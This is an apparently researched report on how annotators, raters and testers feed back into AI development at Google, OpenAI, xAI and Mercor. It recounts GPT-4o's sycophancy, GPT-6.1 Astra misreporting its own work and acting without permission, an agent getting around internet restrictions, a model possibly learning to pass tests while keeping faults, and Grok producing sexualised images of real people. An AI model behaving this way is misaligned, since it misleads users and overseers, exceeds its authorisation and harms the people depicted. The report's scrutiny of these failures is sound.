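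Some Accenture writers and design analysts who work on Google Help got further by bargaining only with the vendor. Their December 2024 agreement covers about 25 people and bans keystroke monitoring, according to Fortune's *Google contract staff reach union deal banning keystroke monitoring* (2024). It also guarantees 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks' severance. This partly supports Google's position, because the vendor improved conditions without its client joining the negotiations. But the vendor can't promise that the client will renew the contract.

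Google refused to bargain with the same group, and on 8 April 2026 the NLRB ruled that the refusal was illegal. Refusing was the only way Google could get a federal court to review the union's certification, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026). Both sides promptly went to court in different circuits. Which court hears the case may decide whether Google is a joint employer, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Tries for Circuit Lottery Win in NLRB Joint Employer Case* (2026) explains.

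GlobalLogic's raters are not part of that case. The union's February 2025 charge, *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025), names only those two companies as employers. A charge filed that March adds Digitive but not Google, so neither charge would settle whether Google employs the raters. The NLRB was slow to act on such charges in 2025, partly because for months it had too few members to issue decisions. In December 2025 an individual filed another charge, alleging coercive rules and retaliation, which was still open in November 2026, according to the board's record of *Global Logic Inc* (2025). It is unclear whether GlobalLogic was still rating answers for Google by then.

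## The GPT-4o update that testers doubted

Google's contract raters had few ways to reach anyone with a say over a release. In April 2025, by contrast, the people deciding whether to launch an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, knew that OpenAI's own employees thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway. The update's main fault was sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

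The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison (2025), a software developer, likened to a good postmortem of a computer outage. It is candid, but OpenAI was describing its own mistake. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees and differs from OpenAI's account on one important point.

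### A reward for pleasing users

InstructGPT had learned from a reward model trained on contractors' rankings. By 2025 OpenAI was combining rewards for whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

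After the launch, one user mockingly asked the chatbot whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential". Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If only the primary signal counts, the frank answer scores 0.3 higher. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65, and it does so whenever approval has more than about 43 per cent of the weight. These scores are invented, and OpenAI did not give its real weights in either of its posts.

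OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation from 29 April, mainly blames too much attention to short-term feedback. The later post more cautiously says that several changes may have contributed. Neither reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that change mattered.

### The tests and the testers

Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy.

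OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users a new version and comparing their reactions with other users'. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily.

The last test was a "vibe check", in which people talk to the model at length to see how it behaves. OpenAI calls these testers "internal experts" and describes them as experienced model designers who know the Model Spec thoroughly. The Times identifies them as Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. They were therefore core staff, with no vendor between them and the people deciding whether to launch. One member said the team found HH too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user with over-the-top language.

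According to OpenAI, testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team used the word on Slack and something vaguer in its test reports. In that case, the reason for the objection did not reach the people deciding, much as a preference label does not record an annotator's reason. If the people deciding had read the channel, OpenAI's description is misleading. The messages would settle this, but they are not public.

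### Launch and rollback

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", even though the evaluations and A/B test results were good. It chose to launch. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither account says who made the final decision.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts rolling out the update |
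| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete, and chief executive Sam Altman announces improved "intelligence and personality" |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of complaints, OpenAI decides to withdraw HH and changes the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, late that night |
| Monday 28 April | A full rollback begins and takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first explanation |
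| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes the longer one |

The rollback did not remove the sycophancy. OpenAI returned users to a version from late March, called GG, which it described as more balanced. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

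Altman and other leaders had also been warned in March by a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigations team was searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for psychological distress. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was live for about five days, so it probably had little to do with most of this harm.

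### The case for launching

The decision to launch was defensible on the evidence, though OpenAI later called it "the wrong call". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the A/B test showed what a sample of them liked. The testers were specialists who had shaped the chatbot's voice for years, and they could easily dislike a change that users enjoyed. OpenAI could also undo a bad update in about a day.

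Blocking every update that testers doubted could stop many more sound updates than faulty ones. As an invented example, suppose that 5 in 100 updates have a serious fault in their behaviour, and that testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5 and about 19 of the 95 sound ones. Only 4 of the 23 doubts, or 17 per cent, would then point to a serious fault, and a veto would block 19 sound updates to stop 4 bad ones. A few days of extra testing after each doubt would be much less disruptive. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so at these rates it would have delayed roughly one of them.

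The user data also deserved less trust than they got. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests count the same ratings. A model trained on approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, even if its answers are no better. Picking the most popular of several versions makes this worse, since the winner may be the one that flatters users most. The tests also could not show whether someone whose business plan the chatbot had praised was still pleased after trying the plan. The testers' judgement did not come from these ratings, which is a good reason to give it more weight than their small number suggests.

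OpenAI's testers had several things that Google's raters lacked, including plenty of time with the model and a channel for comparing notes. But they had no numbers to weigh against the A/B test results and, as far as the public accounts show, no right to delay the launch.

### What a test or a rule could have changed

OpenAI could have had a test for sycophancy by then. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and the Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour. In a simple version, testers ask the model 500 questions twice, once neutrally and once with the user stating a wrong opinion. In the paracetamol example, they might first ask for the toddler's dose and then ask the model to confirm that it is 720 milligrams, an overdose. They count how often the model abandons a right answer to agree with the user. If the old version did so in 10 per cent of cases and the new one in 18 per cent, the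 difference would be too large to attribute to chance.

This version would miss the excessive praise for the soggy cereal cafe, because no answer to that question is strictly wrong. Someone has to judge whether the praise is excessive, and OpenAI later had contractors rate responses for sycophancy. A bad score must also have consequences. OpenAI already had evaluations for hallucination (inventing facts) and deception, but it had used them more to track progress than to block launches.

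A rule for handling dissent could have helped even without a test. OpenAI could have asked testers who objected to attach a few transcripts and name the behaviour that worried them, and required a named executive to reply in writing before the launch. According to the Times, the Model Behavior team had already identified the behaviour. The executive might still have gone ahead, perhaps after extending the A/B test by a week, but would have had to look at the flattering answers and explain why they were acceptable. OpenAI could then have examined that reasoning after the rollback.

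### What OpenAI promised

In its May post, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and give hands-on testing more weight. It would also treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The April post had promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight and to let users choose between personalities.

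OpenAI seems to have kept at least some of this. The system card, or safety report, for GPT-5, released in August 2025, includes results from a sycophancy test. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though that doesn't mean it flatters people less. Users can now choose a personality for ChatGPT.

The evidence on long-term satisfaction is less reassuring. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees. His message linked to a memo that included a goal of raising the number of daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. Daily return was also one of the measures on which HH had won. The target does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since people may come back daily because a product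 serves them well.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The promise to block launches over behaviour is easier to assess, because OpenAI faced a similar choice in September 2026 and this time held the model back. It had planned to release the model, called GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

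According to *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. The model was also less "lazy" and better at finishing difficult tasks without help. As with HH, the fault was closely tied to something many users would have liked.

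This time the researchers could support their concerns with a decline on tests OpenAI already used. OpenAI had reported a new suite of alignment evaluations in its system card for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, including whether a model stays within its authorised scope. This case is good evidence that OpenAI now lets some behavioural problems block a launch, as it promised in 2025. It doesn't show what would happen if the scores were good and the testers still felt uneasy.

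OpenAI also has written thresholds for some dangers. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that the first Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities, so it expanded safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI took these precautions without proof that the model was dangerous, whereas in April 2025 it let good A/B results outweigh testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update.

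It is not publicly known who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The Journal says only that "the company decided". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers, but they could have raised concerns without having the right to stop a release. Jain explained the decision publicly, but that doesn't show that she made it or could have made it alone. The decision may have followed from a threshold, or senior executives may have weighed the results and agreed with her.

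In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) approves of the outcome but objects to a private company making the decision, because competitors have strong incentives to release models that OpenAI would hold back. He also notes the downside for OpenAI, which shelved the model the day before its annual developer conference, while some users were promising to switch to Anthropic.

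But OpenAI also had unusual reasons for caution. It had just paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, and Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down. Another incident would have embarrassed the company far more than a flattering chatbot did in 2025. Without these pressures, OpenAI might not have acted on the researchers' findings.

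NPR calls the decision a delay, while the Journal says OpenAI scrapped the release. The accounts differ partly in wording, because the company plans to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model. It will also look for the root cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. That training could remove the fault, or it could teach a later model to pass the tests while keeping some of the fault. In the second case, OpenAI would again depend on someone noticing that a model with good scores felt slightly off.

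## xAI's directly employed tutors

At OpenAI, a small group of core staff had doubts about the GPT-4o update. Elon Musk's xAI directly employed its annotators as well as its core staff. It calls these annotators AI tutors, and had around 1,500 of them by September 2025. They label and correct the output of Grok, a chatbot that also generates images and posts replies on Musk's social network X. Because the tutors worked for the developer and not a vendor, one who noticed a fault in Grok should have found it easier to report than an annotator at Sama or GlobalLogic did. That September, xAI dismissed about a third of the tutors. Three months later, Grok flooded X with sexualised images of real people. At least one person working on its image generator had been seeing requests for such images since the spring.

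### The human data team

The tutors belong to xAI's human data team. Some were generalists, and others taught Grok a particular field, with separate leaders for finance and for medicine, law and science.

In February 2025 Business Insider described a training document for tutors. It listed topics that Grok should avoid unless a user raised them, including racism and Islamophobia, and said tutors were expected to "spot bias" in answers on those topics. Four workers thought the training methods strongly favoured right-wing beliefs. One believed the tutors' own training filtered out people with left-leaning views. If so, xAI was selecting tutors for agreement, as OpenAI did with its InstructGPT contractors, but in xAI's case the agreement was political. Four people's impressions are weak evidence about such a large team, and xAI did not comment. But the workers spoke anonymously because they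 feared reprisals, so direct employment evidently hadn't made them feel safe to object.

### Five hundred dismissals

On the evening of Friday 12 September 2025, xAI emailed at least 500 tutors to say that it was cutting back its generalists, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*, which relays Business Insider's reporting. The company said it was changing strategy and would expand its group of specialists tenfold. In the days before, it had told tutors to take tests in subjects from science and finance to chatbot safety, which would help decide their future roles. xAI has not published the results, so outsiders can't tell how far they determined who stayed. The tests could measure knowledge of a subject such as chemistry, but probably not what tutors had learned about Grok's failures from months of reading its answers.

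The stated reason is credible because xAI later hired specialists. Perfil reports that it recruited accountants, scientists and comedians in early 2026. By March it was also looking for portfolio managers and credit analysts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). But recognising an abusive image doesn't require a degree, so the people xAI dismissed may have been as useful for that as those it kept.

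The dismissed tutors were due to receive their salaries until their contracts ended on 30 November, about eleven weeks later. That was far better than the six days' notice at Sama. But the contracts had an end date, so the tutors were employees but not permanent ones.

The tutors immediately lost access to xAI's systems. Companies often do this to prevent leaks or sabotage, and it was a sensible precaution with 500 people who had just lost their jobs. xAI could still have interviewed them about Grok's recurring faults, but there is no public sign that it did. Two days of interviews would have used less than 4 per cent of the time it was already paying for.

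### Sexual and illegal material

In spring 2025 xAI sent the human data team a waiver asking them to accept exposure to sexual, violent and otherwise disturbing content. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users, but led to Grok*, an early 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that the waiver alarmed some of the team. xAI had originally advised people on several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. By the summer that had changed, and staff were training Grok on sexual conversations, some of them recordings of real users. Tangermann's *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* quotes workers who felt they were eavesdropping on people who clearly didn't know anyone was listening. Sama's annotators had much the same experience with footage from Meta's glasses.

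xAI offered sexual content for adults as a feature, so much of this was not a failure from its point of view. A tutor who reported that Grok was becoming more explicit would only have confirmed to her managers that the training was working. But xAI's rules banned pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children, and staff reported encountering material that broke these rules.

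Twelve current and former workers told Business Insider in September 2025 that they had regularly come across sexually explicit material, including AI-generated material showing child abuse. Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* notes that other AI companies are struggling with the same problem. In some cases, staff said, Grok had produced the illegal material. The workers were anonymous, and the journalists could hardly examine the illegal material themselves because possessing it is a crime.

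One person who worked with the image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that requests to sexualise pictures of people had been common since spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 per cent of the time. The investigation does not say whether this person was a tutor. The estimate is one worker's recollection of the requests they happened to see, so it may be far from the true rate across all users. But even 30 per cent would have been a serious warning, and xAI had about eight months to check the estimate against its own records before the public saw the same fault.

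### Flags, quarantine and outside reports

xAI told tutors to flag illegal material in an internal system so that the company could quarantine it, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot linked to sexually explicit* (2025). By that September it also required them to tell their managers directly. This was a real reporting route, and better than anything in the public accounts of Google's raters.

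The quarantine was meant to keep the material out of future training data. It does not by itself change the chatbot already in use. If a tutor flagged the 720-milligram overdose from the paracetamol example, a quarantine would stop the next model from learning it, but the current one could still recommend the same dose to another parent. Someone would also have to tell the engineers responsible for the live product. No public source describes what managers did with the reports.

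Reporting outside the company is better documented. US law requires online services to report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. NCMEC said that xAI filed no reports for 2024, although OpenAI and Anthropic did. Fernández (2026), a government affairs executive at xAI, told Senator Charles Grassley in an April 2026 letter that the company filed over 135,000 reports for 2025 and over 127,000 for the first sixteen weeks of 2026. The daily rate therefore roughly tripled, which could reflect more abuse, better detection or both.

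The letter doesn't say how many of these reports began with a tutor's flag. Probably most did not, given the volume of images. xAI's models generated 10 billion images a month in early 2026, according to its parent company's stock-market filing, cited by Herald Business. If 1,000 tutors did nothing but check 500 images a day each, they would see about one image in 900. Software has to do most of the searching, and tutors are more useful for noticing kinds of abuse that the software misses.

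In late 2025 NCMEC told xAI that its reports lacked details the police needed, and by 10 January xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users. Fernández says that every report in 2026 contains the fuller information. According to NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, however, a class action complaint alleges that a report from February 2026 included neither the abusive images nor the suspect's IP address, even after officials had asked for the address several times. Fernández writes that xAI has added IP addresses to its reports but doesn't say when, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict.

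Better reports would help the police find an offender, but an engineer would learn little from the reports about how Grok came to make the image unless somebody at xAI passed on the details.

### Who heard the warnings

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them on other people's photographs. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, used a statistical model to estimate that there were about 3 million sexualised images, including those of men and children. California's attorney general, the British communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations.

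Safety teams at X repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two people who spoke to Siddiqui and colleagues. The same teams struggled to work out which team at xAI to contact. In the CNN report *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, Gold cites a source at X who said that staff had consistently raised concerns about inappropriate content, both internally and with Musk. Another source told her that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and had complained about restrictions on the image generator at a meeting shortly before the scandal.

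If the first of Gold's sources is right, the concerns reached Musk, who had the clearest authority to change Grok. But the source is anonymous and describes concerns about inappropriate content in general. Musk later said he was not aware of any naked images of minors generated by Grok.

None of these accounts traces a warning to a tutor. The public record neither shows nor rules out that a tutor's flag, or the image worker's experience since the spring, reached anyone who could have changed the product. The entries in the flagging system and the managers' messages about them could settle this, and the lawsuit or one of the investigations may still reveal them.

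Better communication might not have changed much, because xAI had strong commercial reasons to leave Grok as it was. Two former employees said more than half of Grok's traffic involved sexual content, according to Herald Business's summary of reporting by The Information. Musk was promoting a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to the chatbot. Grok used to rank dozens of places below ChatGPT among free apps in Apple's store, but it climbed into the top ten during the scandal.

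Restrictions also have drawbacks for users. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that checking whether images show children is feasible but slows the system down, takes more computing and sometimes blocks harmless requests. xAI could have weighed these drawbacks in the spring of 2025. In January 2026, under pressure from several governments, it limited image generation to paying users, and the two companies then said they would block revealing images of real people in places where such images are illegal.

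Very few people at xAI were responsible for acting on warnings. Siddiqui and colleagues report that its AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while Herald Business reports about six late that year. Both could be right if the team grew. In early December, just before the surge in images, three senior staff responsible for safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving.

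A core employee also says that xAI did not listen to his concerns. Devin Kim, an engineer who joined in 2024 and soon rose to a leading position, is suing xAI over his dismissal in September 2025, the month of the tutor layoffs. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, he claims that the co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him just before he was due to present on AI safety to company leaders. His allegations concern discrimination and weapons rather than sexual images. Kim also says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored this, which is hard to reconcile with Gold's account of Musk resisting restrictions. Musk may have wanted tests for catastrophic risks and still disliked limits on images. Kim is suing under California law on retaliation and wrongful discharge, and an employee can bring such a claim against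 the developer more easily than a vendor's annotator could.

### The team since the dismissals

The specialists who replaced the generalists didn't have much stability either. xAI laid off another round of tutors in early March 2026, Perfil reports. Jack Schwaiger, who ran the medicine, law and science teams, left in April, and the head of the finance team has also left. In June xAI replaced Diego Pasini, the head of the whole human data team, with an engineer from Starlink, the satellite internet business of Musk's SpaceX, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). Pasini had led the team since before he finished college. It still had hundreds of members in June, and xAI has published no later count.

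xAI itself had merged with SpaceX earlier in the year, and in July it became SpaceXAI. In November the group laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok's image and video generator, most of that team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. It is unclear whether any of them were tutors. Whoever works on the generator next will have the code and whatever past flags xAI kept, but few colleagues who remember what the company had already tried.

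Much of this turmoil is particular to xAI, whose owner reorganises his companies often and abruptly, so it doesn't show that hiring annotators directly fails. At one company in the Indian study, in-house annotators stayed much longer than outsourced ones. A developer that employs its annotators can choose to offer the same continuity and a direct line to engineers. xAI's tutors had the same employer as the engineers and a system for flagging illegal material, but they had no job security and, as far as outsiders can tell, no right to a reply when they flagged something.

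## Expert marketplaces and OpenAI's Project Lily

xAI's tutors at least knew which chatbot they were correcting. Many doctors, lawyers and screenwriters who do similar work through expert marketplaces such as Mercor don't. OpenAI is among Mercor's clients. In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media published leaked documents and interviews about Project Lily, in which OpenAI's contractors read and criticise real ChatGPT conversations.

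### From a LinkedIn post to "the client"

Katya (a pseudonym), a former freelance journalist, is one of more than 30 workers who spoke to Dzieza (2026) for *You Could Be Next*, a feature in The Verge. She saw a LinkedIn post in which a company called Crossing Hurdles offered copywriting jobs from $45 an hour, and took it for a scam. The link led to Mercor, where an AI interviewer named Melvin asked about her CV. When Mercor offered her a job, she had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Managers didn't tell her whose AI she was training or what the project was for, and referred to the developer only as "the client".

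Project Lily uses the same two companies. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which summarises the 404 Media investigation, reports that Crossing Hurdles recruits some of the reviewers and Mercor handles their pay. A reviewer with a doubt about a guideline would therefore probably take it to a manager at Mercor first, and OpenAI would hear of it only if the manager passed it on.

Katya's second project at Mercor also consisted of rating conversations between a chatbot and what seemed to be real users, many of them practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. It sounds much like Project Lily, but Dzieza doesn't identify the client.

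### Reading and rating a conversation

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors on the project. Suppose one of them receives a conversation in which a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a 12-kilogram toddler. Software called Privacy Filter has already removed names, postal addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. The contractor doesn't see a username but does see a "user memories summary", an overview of the parent's earlier conversations that can include personal circumstances and sometimes a location.

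She first summarises what the parent was trying to do. She then reads several versions of ChatGPT's reply, rates each from 1 to 7 and criticises it. The guidelines tell her to look for flattery, a patronising tone, too many emojis and "AI-speak". ChatGPT also mustn't claim human experience. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, "I found some information" is acceptable but "as a chef, I like to..." is not.

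This record is far more useful than a preference label because the written criticism gives the reviewer's reason. Her summary would also let core staff see whether she had misunderstood the question. She also has context that the InstructGPT contractors lacked. For example, the memories summary may include the child's weight if the parent mentioned it last week, even though today's question leaves it out.

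The same context makes the work intrusive. OpenAI acknowledges that Privacy Filter can miss unusual identifying details, especially in short conversations. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote secret. On OpenAI's consumer plans, the setting that allows this use of conversations is on by default. Anthropic told 404 Media that it reviews conversations only from users who have opted in. A phone number left in a conversation reveals a fault in the filter that hardly anyone except a reviewer could notice. A button for reporting such leaks would take OpenAI little effort to build, but it is unclear whether reviewers have one.

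### Judging tone without checking facts

Project Lily reviewers flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade factual accuracy. Other people check conversations for signs that someone may be in danger. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one more team must be checking facts. That is likely, but the leaked material doesn't describe one.

OpenAI has good reasons to divide the work. A screenwriter can recognise a patronising sentence without knowing pharmacology, and a physician's time is better spent checking doses than emojis. Reviewers may also be more consistent when they judge one quality at a time than when they have to weigh five.

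But a reviewer sometimes needs to know the facts to recognise sycophancy. Suppose the parent writes that she thinks the dose is 720 milligrams, and ChatGPT politely agrees. A reviewer who knows that the right dose is 180 milligrams will see that the chatbot accepted her mistake. One who doesn't know will see a brief, professional answer and might give it 6 out of 7.

A fact-checker who sees only the final answer could catch the error and still miss its cause. She may record a gap in medical knowledge, and core staff may respond by adding more medical training data. That won't help if the model already gives 180 milligrams whenever nobody suggests another figure. To find the cause, someone has to look at both the tone and the facts of the same conversation. If one team checks tone and another checks facts, and each reads a random 1 in 1,000 conversations, only 1 in a million will reach both.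 OpenAI could instead send the fact-checkers every conversation in which a user states a belief and ChatGPT agrees.

### Guidelines that keep changing

One reviewer, paid more than $50 an hour, called the work "very rote" and said the guidelines often changed and sometimes contradicted one another. This is one account from a project with hundreds of reviewers, but it fits what Dzieza heard about how developers order data. A developer that finds its model weak in chemistry orders a batch of data from chemists and pauses the project to see how the data affects the model. It may then ask for something slightly different. A new guideline can therefore mean that core staff have read the last batch and learned from it.

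Changes to the guidelines still cause problems if nobody records which version reviewers used for each rating. Suppose a reply with one emoji gets a 6 on Monday and a 4 on Thursday. The reviewers may disagree, or the rule on emojis may have changed on Wednesday. Without that record, core staff could mistake the lower score for a decline in the model.

Contradictions are harder to defend, because reviewers have to guess which rule to follow. They could consult OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), but the public version may not include every detail. They could also ask a manager, but Chris, a former television writer who has worked on several Mercor projects, says that workers who explained a problem in Slack could get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, captioned "Use your judgment". He and other professionals complained to Dzieza about managers barely out of university. People who joined during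 Mercor's 2025 recruiting drive were more positive, partly because they had human supervisors to ask, which is unusual on such platforms.

### Contractors who check contractors

Some OpenAI projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document that Cox (2026) describes in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. That is 250 times as many as the InstructGPT team, and too many to question the researchers directly in a chat room, so OpenAI's projects have a further layer of contractors who review other contractors' work.

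These second readers could be very useful for finding failures. A person who checks the work of fifty contractors may notice that four of them have described the same odd answer, which each thought was a one-off. But the instructions Cox quotes are about catching contractors who use AI.

The ban on AI makes sense because if an annotator submits ChatGPT's criticism of a conversation as her own, OpenAI gets ChatGPT's assessment of its own output, labelled as human judgement. Mercor says its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. GlobalLogic, by contrast, told raters to ask Gemini about anything they didn't know, according to one of Google's raters.

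A more familiar worry is model collapse, the gradual decline of models trained on other models' text. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* rightly notes that the 404 Media report doesn't prove this has happened to OpenAI's models. The report establishes that some contractors cheat, but outsiders don't know how many. Two of the three OpenAI contractors Cox interviewed said that people had lost their jobs over it, and one said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, which could mean thirty people or three hundred.

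Reviewers have to recognise AI use by eye, because the instructions forbid detection software as unreliable. Reviewers may not use AI themselves either, even for translation. They look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots and work submitted very quickly, and they must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They may not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, because that would help cheats avoid detection.

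That last rule is a reasonable defence against cheating, but it makes mistakes hard to correct. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 contractors use AI, and that reviewers catch 80 per cent of them and wrongly suspect 2 per cent of the rest. They would identify 400 cheats and 190 honest people, so about a third of the suspects would be innocent. These rates are invented, but the problem will arise whenever honest contractors greatly outnumber cheats. If Mercor dismissed all 590, the 190 honest contractors couldn't rebut the evidence against them because they wouldn't have seen it.

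Good annotators may be especially likely to be mistaken for cheats. An annotator who has seen ChatGPT confuse daily and single doses thirty times will recognise the error quickly, and may well write "gives the daily maximum as a single dose" each time. Her work can look suspicious to a reviewer because it is fast and repetitive. Mercor could protect her without revealing the clues it uses to detect cheating if it had a second person who knows the subject reread her work before dismissing her.

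### Choosing the worst answer on purpose

Another contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose at random and sometimes picked the worst response, to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

They may be right if many people judge each response, because one saboteur among 100 raters shifts the result by about a percentage point. But when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, it usually asked only one contractor to label each comparison. If that contractor is a saboteur, the reward model has no other label for those two answers, and it learns from the saboteur's label as it would from an honest one.

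Developers can catch such people by hiding comparisons with a known answer among the ordinary tasks. With two responses to choose from, someone who picks at random will get about half of these right, while someone who always picks the worse one will get almost none. A contractor who alternates between the two will get about a quarter right, which is still easy to spot after a few dozen tests.

The indirect damage may be greater. A developer that knows some raters choose badly on purpose has good reason to distrust anyone who often disagrees with the majority. But a nurse who rejects a fluent answer that recommends an overdose also disagrees with the majority, and if the label records only her choice, the developer can't distinguish her from a saboteur. Written criticism of the kind Project Lily requires would help, because she can explain that 720 milligrams is the maximum for a whole day.

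### Paying people to find failures

Some marketplace projects pay professionals to write requests that make a model fail, which workers call "stumpers". Finding one takes time, because models fail in unexpected places. Dzieza writes that a model that can solve advanced physics questions may still give directions that involve changing between train lines that don't connect. Workers then write a rubric for the task and sometimes a "golden output", the ideal answer. Other workers write out the reasoning that leads to that answer.

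Mercor has teams of professionals act out a company's work. They get email accounts and calendars and write a hundred or more documents, for instance about a fictional mining company that is considering data centres. A second team uses the documents to set tasks that an AI model can't complete. If the client receives all of this, it has a fuller record of the model's failures than any of the annotation work described so far provides, including what the model got wrong, what an expert would have done and why.

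Time pressure can make even this record unreliable. A retail expert's time limit for producing each stumper was cut from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off Insightful, the monitoring software, and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to word her request so that they couldn't answer it. She then had another chatbot make the prompt sound more human. The client presumably took the result for a weakness that a retail professional had found. It may have been real, but chatbots had suggested it, and the weaknesses they suggest aren't necessarily the ones that cause problems for a shop manager.

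Chris distorted a different part of the record, the time his tasks took. He feared dismissal, so he turned Insightful off while he read the instructions and kept working unpaid when he ran over the target time. He says he had seen people admit in Slack that a tricky task had taken too long, and they were gone the next day. If a task takes five hours and the log shows three and a half, the vendor's records understate the work by 30 per cent. The vendor may then promise the client the next batch at a price that forces everyone to hurry.

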